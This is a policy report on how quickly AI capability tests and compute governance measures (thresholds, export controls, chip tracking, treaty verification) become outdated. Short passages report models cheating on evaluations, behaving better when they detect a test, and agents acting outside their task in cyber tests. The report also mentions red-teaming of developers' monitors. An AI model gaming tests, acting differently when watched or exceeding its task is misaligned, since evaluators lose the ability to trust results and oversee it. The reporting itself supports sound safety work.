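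METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February. By METR's corrected estimate, the model had a horizon of about 12 hours, and the test suite was reliable up to 16 hours. Going from 12 to 16 hours takes about 0.4 doublings, so with a doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach the suite's limit in about six weeks. METR posted its notice eleven weeks later.

Exams with fixed questions have lasted longer. Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, in January 2025, when the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools such as web search. The exam's makers have since issued a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 68% on that version by October, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

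AI agents have more room to improve on the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which measures how often an agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Opus 5.5, which it had launched seven weeks earlier. The odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, rose 27-fold in 13 months. If they kept rising at that rate, the best agent would reach 90% around September 2027, but two scores are a weak basis for a forecast.

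AISI's tests of hacking ability had to become much harder in a short time. In May 2024, the best models could solve more than half of a set of puzzles written for high-school students (AISI, 2024). By early 2026, AISI had built two "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. By early May, two models had completed one of these simulations, and AISI then built a harder one. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten it.

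| Test | Introduced | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first suite | March 2025 | METR enlarged it in January 2026 | 10 months |
| METR's enlarged suite | January 2026 | Unreliable above 16 hours by May 2026 | 3 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Best score 74.2% in November 2026 | 22 months, nearing saturation |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | Best score 41.3% in November 2026 | 13 months, still useful |
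| AISI's hardest cyber range | 2026 | Two models beat it in the first round | none |

A test that the best models pass can still be useful for weaker ones. AISI uses its cyber tests to track how far open models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. It found a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A test can also show a government clearly that a model can carry out a long cyberattack, even if it can't show how much more the model could do.

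Once a model passes the hardest available tests, evaluators can't use them to show that it lacks dangerous abilities. In November 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a model is safe because it can't mount cyberattacks, an argument that depends on tests the model fails. If a model beats the hardest available cyber range, its developer has to argue instead that safeguards would stop people from misusing it, and evaluators have to test those safeguards.

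### Why replacements take longer to make

AISI says that by November 2024 its staff had spent thousands of hours on its early tests. Making a new test has since become harder for several reasons.

Measuring how long a task takes humans requires paying people to do it. The professionals who attempt METR's tasks have about five years' experience on average, and paying them costs more as the tasks get longer. As an invented example, suppose a suite has 50 tasks and three people attempt each one at $100 an hour. Measuring the human times would cost $15,000 if each attempt takes an hour, and $600,000 if each takes a 40-hour week.

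More funding wouldn't remove all of the delay, either. If METR wanted a suite to last two years, starting from models with a horizon of one working week, and horizons kept growing at the recent rate, its longest tasks would need to take a person about two years. By the time a person had finished one of these tasks, the suite would be out of date. METR couldn't speed this up by dividing a task among many people, because it chooses tasks that don't split easily into independent parts. It counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

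METR can estimate how long a task would take people instead of timing them, and already does for most of its longest tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR "estimated" the tasks it added in November would take people far longer than the originals. But estimates add uncertainty, and so do failed human attempts, because METR averages only the successful ones. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures would raise models' horizons by 28–47%, and for some tasks no human succeeded.

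Checking the results is also more work than it used to be. The thousand or so runs in a METR evaluation should take a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks. Software breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated, for example by getting a passing score without doing the work. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions many cases of cheating by GPT-5. By July 2026, AISI had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

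METR has limited staff and skips some models altogether. When it posted its notice in May, it had no time-horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, all recent models.

Testing how a model behaves is even harder than testing what it can do. METR's 2026 progress report explains that models can usually detect a test, and that they behave better when they do. One solution would be simulations that models can't distinguish from real use, but METR doesn't know whether these are feasible.

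Test results also depend on how much computing a model may use during the test. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual limit changed how capable models seemed and how fast the best ones appeared to be improving. A test with a low limit can therefore underestimate a model, but raising the limit makes the test more expensive to run.

Sometimes an entire evaluation method goes out of date. METR used to measure how much AI speeds up programmers by randomly assigning their tasks to be done with or without it. Early in 2026, it concluded that this method was no longer reliable. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Others were running several AI agents on different tasks at once, so the time spent on any one task was a poor measure of the speedup.

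METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tried a replacement method that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. Each participant had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using one of two randomly assigned models. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The method measures how much more one model helps than another, but not how much either helps compared with no AI, and it still takes a full working day from each participant.

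Replacing a test can also break the link with older results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that METR didn't retest any model from before 2023 on the enlarged suite, so its long-run trend combines scores from two sets of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian sensibly recommend using diagnostic plots to check that the measure still works whenever a suite grows to include longer tasks, though this adds another step to the update.

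Evaluators may not fall behind for good. METR did release its longer tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues, who presented them, acknowledged the problem in their title, which describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Sayash Kapoor, who has argued that AI will transform the economy slowly, welcomed the more open-ended tasks in the same update. But METR needed almost ten months to replace a suite that had gone out of date in three months. AI can't yet do this work for METR, whose staff found none of the tests designed by models useful.

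### From testing models to watching developers

AISI at first tested finished models shortly before release. Like the AI Act's research exemption, that approach misses models that escape while their developers are still testing them. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, AISI acknowledged that progress in recent months had "outpaced several practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems". It added that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model.

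AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests in August 2026 after AI agents acted outside their task. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI could resume most evaluation.

In its October statement, AISI proposed working with developers on better practices, which could later become technical standards, but stressed that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". It has also begun to examine what happens inside companies. In July it described how one of its teams looks for weaknesses by attacking the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. METR has done similar work at OpenAI and Anthropic.

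The main reason to think a good evaluation body can stay useful much longer than its tests is that its staff can move on to new problems. People who wrote puzzles for chatbots in 2024 can study monitoring systems in 2026. But AISI can test a released model with the access any customer has, while it needs a company's permission to study that company's internal systems, so it depends more on developers as it turns to the new risks.

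### Respected, but easy to refuse

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call AISI "highly effective". They point out that its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, and that it attracts excellent technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. Safety organisations around the world use its testing software, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. The count of vulnerabilities comes from the government's own annual report, but the other evidence is easier for outsiders to check. A House of Commons committee that wants much tougher rules for AI also praised AISI's "invaluable work".

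The case against relying on AISI to test new models became much stronger in September 2026. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

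AISI got its access back after 17 days, but by then the public could already use the models. AISI's main job was to test them before release, so if the reports are accurate, the delay defeated the purpose of that testing for three models at once. In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified the same weakness. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models. The committee observes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies will give access before release or report incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

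Both views are right, because one concerns AISI's ability to test models and the other concerns its access to them. AISI's record shows that its staff can find real problems in the models they see, but they may not get access to the next one. Without a model to test, an evaluation body is ineffective, even if its tests are excellent and its design is up to date.

Independent evaluators also depend on a company's terms. When METR studied AI research at Anthropic, the company could redact the published report, but METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern.

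A legal right of access would help AISI deal with a reluctant company. It would help less if an allied government were reluctant, because the most advanced developers are mostly American or Chinese and, as the committee accepts, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could require tests before a company sells a model there, but the company could respond by launching later in Britain than elsewhere, and the requirement would not cover a model that the company uses only internally.

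A new law would also take time, as the AI Office's 30 months show, and it might make developers less willing to share more than the law requires. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should rely less on early access and do more work that doesn't need it, such as researching AI security and helping British testing companies grow. AISI would then be less fragile, but also less able to warn the government about a dangerous model before its release.

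British law cannot bind the White House, so dependable access would probably need an international agreement. The committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027. If work on the convention started that year and took as long as other treaties have, it would come into force around 2031.

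## How long do compute governance regimes take, and how soon do they age?

Much of the appeal of compute governance is that an inspector can count chips without access to any model, whereas an evaluation body needs that access. Its tools are training compute thresholds, export controls on chips, checks on where chips are and what they do, and verification of international agreements. A government can write a threshold or an export rule within months, but building stronger security into most of the world's AI chips would take years, and rival states would need something like it before they could trust each other to limit training.

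### Training compute thresholds

The AI Act's threshold is 10^25 operations, and American rules have used 10^26. The H100, one of Nvidia's main AI chips, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. At that speed, 10,000 H100s reach 10^25 operations in about a month and 10^26 in almost ten months.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, in January 2025. California's governor signed a law in September 2025 that uses the same threshold. Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a developer can work out the compute before training starts, so a rule can apply before anybody has tested the model.

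The weakness of compute governance is that training needs less compute over time. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives estimates ranging from threefold to 60-fold.

Negotiators agreed on the EU's AI Act in December 2023, and the AI Office could enforce its rules for models above the compute threshold from August 2026, 32 months later. At the threefold rate, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 19 in that time, so a developer could match a model that had needed 10^25 operations in 2023 with about 5 × 10^23, which roughly 500 H100s could perform in a month. The threshold would have had to fall to the same level to keep covering models of that capability. At the 60-fold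 rate, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of about 55,000.

Real models show the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about twice the EU's threshold, and that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24, well below it. On Epoch's capability index, the original GPT-4 from March 2023 scores 126 and Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148. This 22-point difference is almost three times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. By these estimates, the EU would presume that a new model trained exactly like GPT-4 poses a systemic risk, but would not presume this of Kimi K2.5, which is much more capable.

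The threshold misses new models at GPT-4's level, but this may not matter much, because such models have been widely available for years without causing a catastrophe. Missing Kimi K2.5 is more of a problem, since it scores only two points below GPT-5.

Another gap, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), is that the EU's threshold, the revoked American one and the benchmarks in an emerging British code don't cover extra computation when a model is used. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this extra computation could make a model below a threshold as powerful as those above it. But Ord adds that a model at GPT-4's level, given 100,000 times as much computation, might not make good use of most of the extra.

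Ord suggests keeping 10^26 for all models and adding a lower threshold, such as 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long computation. The lower threshold would probably cover Kimi K2.5. It could also cover DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which Epoch puts between 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24, so regulators would have many more models to oversee.

Some researchers would abandon fixed compute thresholds, including Hooker, who calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Ansari would keep them as a first screen, which seems right because a threshold still identifies the developers that spend the most on training, even though it has become a poor guide to which models are dangerous. The Commission can also amend the AI Act's threshold without new legislation.

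### Export controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined those chips by how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered China chips that stayed within the limits, and BIS changed the criteria in October 2023. In December 2024 BIS added controls on the high-speed memory that AI chips need.

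The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 was far more ambitious. It divided the world into three groups: 18 close allies that could buy chips almost freely, a large middle group with caps on what each country could buy, and countries under US arms embargoes, which could buy almost nothing. It also restricted exports of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule. A change of government ended the rule before advances in AI had made its design outdated.

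Since then the controls have been both loosened and tightened. The administration allows some sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a generation older than its Blackwell chips. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that companies need a licence to sell advanced chips to any firm whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the firm itself is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that this may have ended an 18-month gap in enforcement, although Trump officials disputed whether the gap existed.

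BIS issued another rule on 16 November. It adds restrictions on chips for data centres in more than 20 countries under arms embargoes, and requires new licences to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get the licences. All five countries were in the Diffusion rule's middle group, so the new rule restores part of what the US had dropped 18 months earlier.

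BIS can act this quickly because it is allowed to skip the usual public consultation. It issued the November rule as an "interim final rule", which agencies often reserve for emergencies, and CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) describes the rule as temporary. But a later administration can reverse such a rule about as easily as BIS can issue it.

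A statute would be harder to reverse. In July 2026, members of Congress moved to put three export-control measures into the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for them on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval needed to attach them, and congressional leaders were about to publish the bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

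One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. At the recent rate, the longest time horizon of any model would double five times during that period.

A better AI model doesn't by itself make export controls on chips outdated, but their definitions need revising as chips improve. The controls would also lose most of their effect if China could make enough advanced chips of its own, which it is trying to do.

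### Chip location checks and other hardware

An export rule works better if the government can find out where the chips are. The cheapest way to do this continuously is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. The chip proves its identity with a unique secret key.

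*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists this check among ten that could be ready in about a year. The software would cost less than $1 million to develop, and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which should appear first on Blackwell chips.

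Other checks on the list need little or no new technology. Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with export records. BIS could pick chips at random and ask their owners to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate within a day or two. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be small, because data centres already remove chips that fail. One American supercomputing centre with 1,056 advanced chips replaced about 0.45% of them a year, or roughly five.

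The difficulty is finding people to do the checking. BIS has a small budget and old technology, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million requested for the 2027 financial year would be enough. They therefore favour checks by exporters or independent auditors, but the US has no system for accrediting such auditors.

Congress has taken longer to consider these checks than engineers would need to build them. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 and said the technology already existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that tracking is feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,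 Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, is one of the three measures that Congress may attach to the defence bill. The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose location signals, inspections or another method. If the act becomes law in December 2026, it will have spent 19 months in Congress, and the requirement could start as late as December 2027, 31 months after the bill was introduced.

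Rehman, who has no legal background, complains that some of the act's deadlines allow more time than Rehman expects advanced AI to take to arrive. The deadlines are only upper limits, though, and Nvidia's work on its own version should make them easier to meet early.

Stronger security takes longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers tamper-resistant devices that could control or report what a chip does. Developers could add a small secure processor to existing chips or servers and seal it in a tamper-proof enclosure, or they could design the security into new chips, which would then have to replace or outnumber the old ones.

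| Measure | Estimated time | Source of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks, inspections and customer checks | about 1 year | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Secure processor and enclosure added to existing chips | 1–3 years | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| New chips with stronger security, until they dominate the stock | 2–5 years | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
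| Any measure that still lacks key components | 5–10 years | Ansari |

These are researchers' estimates, and large projects usually take longer than planned. The work also has to happen largely in sequence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends development and small trials first, then attacks by the best available security experts, and only then manufacture. Skipping the attacks would save time, but a flaw discovered later might be in millions of chips.

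A hypothetical example shows why replacing the installed chips is harder than it looks. Suppose the computing power of the world's AI chips triples every year, nobody retires old chips, and every chip added from January 2029 has the security feature. Two years later, chips with the feature provide eight-ninths of all computing power, and the other ninth comes from the AI chips that already existed in January 2029. If training has also become three times as efficient each year, those old chips can now train models that would have needed nine times as many chips two years earlier.

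Location checks should age slowly, because a chip's position doesn't depend on the model running on it. A feature that checks whether a chip is training a model or running one could age faster. Barnett warns that future methods may blur that distinction.

### Verifying an international agreement

American officials enforcing an export rule can usually count on American chipmakers to cooperate. An international agreement is harder to verify, because a government that wanted to break it could direct its own chip designers, manufacturers and cloud companies to help. Baker, Kulp and colleagues found that, as of early 2025, hardly anyone was working on the technical problems this creates. They list $4.1 million in research grants for secure hardware in 2024 and $2–10 million more expected in 2025. Even the higher total is not much more than the top estimate of what it would cost to run location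 servers for one year.

Under such an agreement, Barnett writes, states might ban training runs above a certain amount of compute, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and let each other check compliance. They might also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development, but the paper also covers agreements that would only slow it or require certain safety techniques.

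Barnett thinks states would need the research restrictions if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. Otherwise, progress in algorithms would soon let developers build more dangerous models below the limit. An agreement on chips alone could therefore become outdated much sooner than the chips' security features.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists preparations that need to start early even if leaders later become determined to act. These include secure hardware, data centres that both sides trust, tracking of chips and their supply chain, and protection of trained models against theft. It estimates that a programme to build more secure chips that started in January 2027 would finish between January 2029 and January 2032. Judging by other treaties, negotiation and ratification could take almost four years, so a treaty whose negotiation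 began at the same time might enter into force around the end of 2030.

The chips and the treaty could therefore be ready at about the same time, but only if governments pay for the chips before they know what the treaty will require. If they wait for the treaty, secure chips might not make up most of the stock until the mid-2030s.

A simpler agreement could start sooner. Barnett suggests that if states didn't trust the monitoring technology, they could switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let rival inspectors confirm it. This would need little research, but the chips would do no useful work, so leaders would probably accept it only in an emergency. Intrusive inspection between rivals has some precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other check nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

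Even a well-designed agreement could become outdated once a sufficiently dangerous model exists. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to Barnett, but a handful can run it afterwards. States would then have to monitor far smaller groups of chips. Promising to delete the model wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove that no copy remains.

Ansari surveyed twenty measures for models in use. The technology needed for fifteen of them is already in commercial use, but Ansari rates none of them adequate when a highly capable state is running the model. The first result is more encouraging for domestic regulators than for treaty negotiators. Both results depend largely on one person's ratings, although a second rater checked seven of the readiness scores and agreed on five.

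### How long a restriction on the leading models holds

Governments may prefer to restrict only the most capable models, since few companies make them. Most of those models are closed, meaning customers use them through the developer's service. Anyone can download open-weight models, and their developers can't withdraw copies that people already have. A restriction on the leading closed models therefore works only until an open-weight model catches up.

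Open-weight models catch up with the frontier in a matter of months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The lag was longer on individual skills. In September 2026 it was about seven months for understanding photos of furniture assembly, and in October it was six to seven months for cyber capabilities. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put the overall lag at about three months.

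The true lag may be somewhat longer. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Private questions are harder for developers to prepare for, so those results are probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work. However, Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the leading models' performance within a year.

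If open-weight models lag closed models by four months, a restriction that takes effect the day a closed model appears would have four months before an open-weight model matched the closed one. If the government took three of those months to write the restriction, one month would be left. The EU's Code of Practice took about nine months to write, longer than all but the longest of these lags. Governments would therefore need to write the rules before the model exists, or find a way to cover open-weight models too.

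The restriction might itself lengthen the lag, because open-weight developers learn partly from closed models and could take longer to catch up if the best ones were less available. The lag figures come from a period when customers could use most closed models freely, so they don't measure this effect. But even if the effect doubled a four-month lag, restricting only the leading models would gain time to prepare without providing a lasting safeguard.

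### Can rules about chips outlast rules about models?

Supporters of compute governance reply that chips are physical objects, which makes them harder to copy than models. A few factories make almost all the best chips, using equipment and memory from a few suppliers. Barnett points out that new methods of making chips have taken decades to mature, so production is unlikely to spread widely soon. Most of the world's AI computing power is also in relatively few large data centres. Governments can track new chips from the factory without knowing anything about the models that will run on them.

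A chip register set up in 2027 would still be useful in 2032 if owners kept it up to date, but no one can expect a safety test from 2027 to last that long. This is a strong argument for building the chip measures first. However, tracking most chips helps only if the untracked ones are too few to matter, and the number that is safe to ignore falls as training takes fewer chips.

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips for a month when a regime begins. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, the same training takes about 370 chips after three years and a single chip after a little over eight. If it falls 60-fold each year, a single chip is enough after a little over two years. This calculation ignores chip memory limits, which would delay that point, and chip improvements, which would bring it closer. Barnett expects that compute governance would probably become infeasible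 if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

The useful life of a chip regime depends heavily on a rate that researchers know only to within a factor of 20. At the slow end of that range, states have time to build secure chips, negotiate an agreement and use it for several years. At the fast end, building the chips alone could take longer than the regime would last.

Restricting compute may slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* raises this possibility and notes that some algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop. A regime that worked could therefore stay useful for longer, but the slowdown would begin only once its limits were in force.

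## What are the odds that a safety project is finished while its design still fits?

A safety project is finished in time if building it takes less time than AI takes to outgrow its design. Nobody knows either duration in advance, but planners can treat each as a range and calculate how likely the first is to be shorter. The model below is an original illustration, not a published forecast, and most of its inputs are assumptions.

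### A simple model

Let *P* be the planned time in months and *R* the overrun ratio, the actual time divided by the planned time. The project then takes *D* = *P* × *R* months. Let *L* be the number of months the design stays useful after the designers settle it.

*R* and *L* are lognormal in the model, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This suits quantities that can't be negative and that grow by multiplication, as delays do when one late task holds up several others. *Performance Variability and Project Dynamics* (Huberman and Wilkinson, 2018) gives a theoretical reason to expect lognormal finishing times. In its model of a large project, work on one task creates a varying amount of extra work on others. When that amount varies little, finishing times follow a bell curve, but above a certain level of variation they become lognormal, with a few projects finishing extremely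 late.

If *R* and *L* are independent, the chance that *D* is less than *L* is

Φ( ln(median *L* / median *D*) / √(σR² + σL²) )

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and σR and σL are the standard deviations of ln *R* and ln *L*, which measure how widely overruns and useful lives vary. Φ converts a number into a probability, which is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below that number. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%.

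The formula works because a project finishes in time exactly when ln *L* − ln *D* is positive. Since ln *L* and ln *D* are independent and each follows a bell curve, their difference also follows a bell curve, with centre ln(median *L* / median *D*) and standard deviation √(σR² + σL²).

Suppose σR is 0.4, σL is 0.6 and the median useful life is 30 months. A median overrun ratio of 1.45 is reasonable, since the nuclear projects discussed earlier had a median of 1.40 and the British IT projects 1.51. A 24-month plan then has a median duration of 34.8 months, and about two-thirds of such projects take between 23 and 52 months. About two-thirds of designs stay useful for between 16 and 55 months.

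For this project, ln(30 / 34.8) is −0.148 and √(0.16 + 0.36) is 0.721. Dividing the first by the second gives −0.206, and Φ(−0.206) is about 42%.

| Plan | Median overrun | Median time to build | Chance the design still fits | Average useful service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | none | 24 months | 62% | 14 months |
| 24 months | 45% | 34.8 months | 42% | 9 months |
| 6 months (first version) | 45% | 8.7 months | 96% | 27 months |

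The last column shows how long a project stays useful after completion, on average, counting projects that finish too late as zero. A six-month version would probably do less than the full project, so each of its 27 months of service may be worth less.

The next table changes one input at a time for the 24-month plan with a 45% overrun.

| Input | Low value | Chance | High value | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
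| Median useful life | 15 months | 12% | 60 months | 77% |
| Planned time | 12 months | 77% | 48 months | 12% |
| Median overrun ratio | 1.0 | 62% | 2.0 | 26% |
| σL | 0.3 | 38% | 1.0 | 45% |
| σR | 0.2 | 41% | 0.8 | 44% |

Halving the planned time raises the chance of finishing in time as much as doubling the useful life does. The two spreads make little difference here because the median duration and the median life are close together. They matter more when the medians are far apart. For example, raising σR to 0.8 cuts the six-month version's chance from 96% to 89%.

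The median useful life is the most important unknown. Planners choose the planned time and can look up past overruns, but nobody has records of how long AI safety designs last. The assumed 30 months also depends on how fast AI improves. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's old estimate that the time horizon doubled every seven months, so 30 months would bring 4.3 doublings. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, that many take 15 months. If the median design lasts only 4.3 doublings, the chance of finishing while the design still fits falls from 42% to 13%.

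### When the design keeps changing

We have assumed so far that the team doesn't change its design after settling on it. If the team instead revises the design whenever AI changes, the design should still fit when the project is finished, but the project will take longer.

Suppose the project needs *W* months of work if AI stands still, plus *r* months of revision each time the time horizon doubles. If the horizon doubles every *d* months and the whole project takes *T* months, there will be *T*/*d* doublings along the way. Therefore

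*T* = *W* + *r* × *T*/*d*

*T* = *W* / (1 − *r*/*d*)

With 24 months of basic work and two months of revision per doubling, the project takes 33.6 months if the horizon doubles every 7 months, and 54 months if it doubles every 3.6 months. The second figure is so high because the horizon keeps doubling during revisions, which makes more revisions necessary. At that rate, the horizon doubles 6.7 times during the basic work, which adds 13.3 months of revision. It doubles another 3.7 times during those months, which adds 7.4 more months, and so on.

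Each month, the team makes a net 1 − *r*/*d* months of progress, or 0.44 months at the recent rate. If *r* reaches *d*, net progress falls to zero and the team never finishes.

The doubling time could also change during the project. If it were 7 months for the first year and 3.6 months after that, the same project would take about 47 months. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding success, took up a sizeable share of spending on compute. Growth had not slowed by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimates that AI is already making AI progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. If the horizon started doubling 1.8 times as fast as it does now, it would double every two months, and a project that needed two months of revision per doubling would never finish.

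Nobody has measured *r* for a safety project, but Europe's first AI standard, EN 18286, gives a rough upper limit. It took 41 months instead of 23. If revisions caused by AI progress explained the whole delay, and the horizon doubled every 131 days during that time, *r* would be about 1.9 months. But the deadline was unrealistic and the law changed, so the true figure was probably much lower. If *r* is 0.5 months, the 24-month project takes only 28 months at the recent rate. Revision is therefore a smaller threat to standards on company procedures than the 54-month example suggests. It is a bigger threat to test suites, which need harder tasks after every few doublings.

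Engineering researchers have found similar thresholds. *Tipping point failure and robustness in single development projects* uses a model to show how rework can overwhelm progress and make a project fail. *Past the Tipping Point* finds a threshold for whole organisations, beyond which urgent problem-solving spreads quickly from a few projects to all the others. A small evaluation body could face this if the people who repair its old tests are also supposed to write new ones.

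The formula treats the project as a single task, but a revision to one part often creates work on others. In an invented example from Huberman and Wilkinson, a team is building a program's user interface, database connection and networking. If the parts were independent, after a week 65%, 60% and 70% of the work on them would remain. But work on each part creates rework on the others, so 90%, 97% and 84% remain.

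Adding staff doesn't solve the problem immediately. *Impact of Software Requirement Volatility Pattern on Project Dynamics* (2011), a simulation study based on real change requests, notes that organisations need time to find the right people and assign them to a project that has grown.

Past overruns already include some revisions, so adding the redesign formula to the 45% overrun would count part of the delay twice. The resulting estimate, 78 months for the 24-month plan, would be too high.

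### Estimates for a standard, a test suite and a hardware measure

The estimates below are ranges because neither the build time nor the useful life of a real safety project is known precisely. They use the same spreads as before. The low end of each range combines the longest build time with the shortest useful life, and the high end combines the shortest build time with the longest useful life.

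**A European standard on human oversight.** The median time from request to legal effect is 36 to 46 months, based on ISO's usual three years per standard and the current schedule for the unfinished AI standards. The assumed median time before the design stops fitting is 24 to 60 months. Oversight rules from 2023 already fit AI agents poorly, so a design seems unlikely to fit for much longer than five years.

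**A test suite for the most capable models.** METR took about ten months to replace each of its last two suites, so the estimated build time is 8 to 12 months. If the longest tasks are 8 to 64 times as long as the best model's time horizon when METR chooses them, the suite can remain useful until that horizon has doubled three to six times, which would take 11 to 22 months at the recent rate. Reaching 22 months would require tasks that take a person more than a year, so METR would have to estimate their length.

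Tests in general seem to last longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-based tests and found 29 saturated. The share was 43% for tests released in the previous 24 months and 55% for those more than 60 months old, which suggests a median life of several years. But the paper selected tests that were still in use and had up-to-date results, so it probably leaves out many that people had abandoned. METR's experience is a better guide for a suite that has to measure the strongest models.

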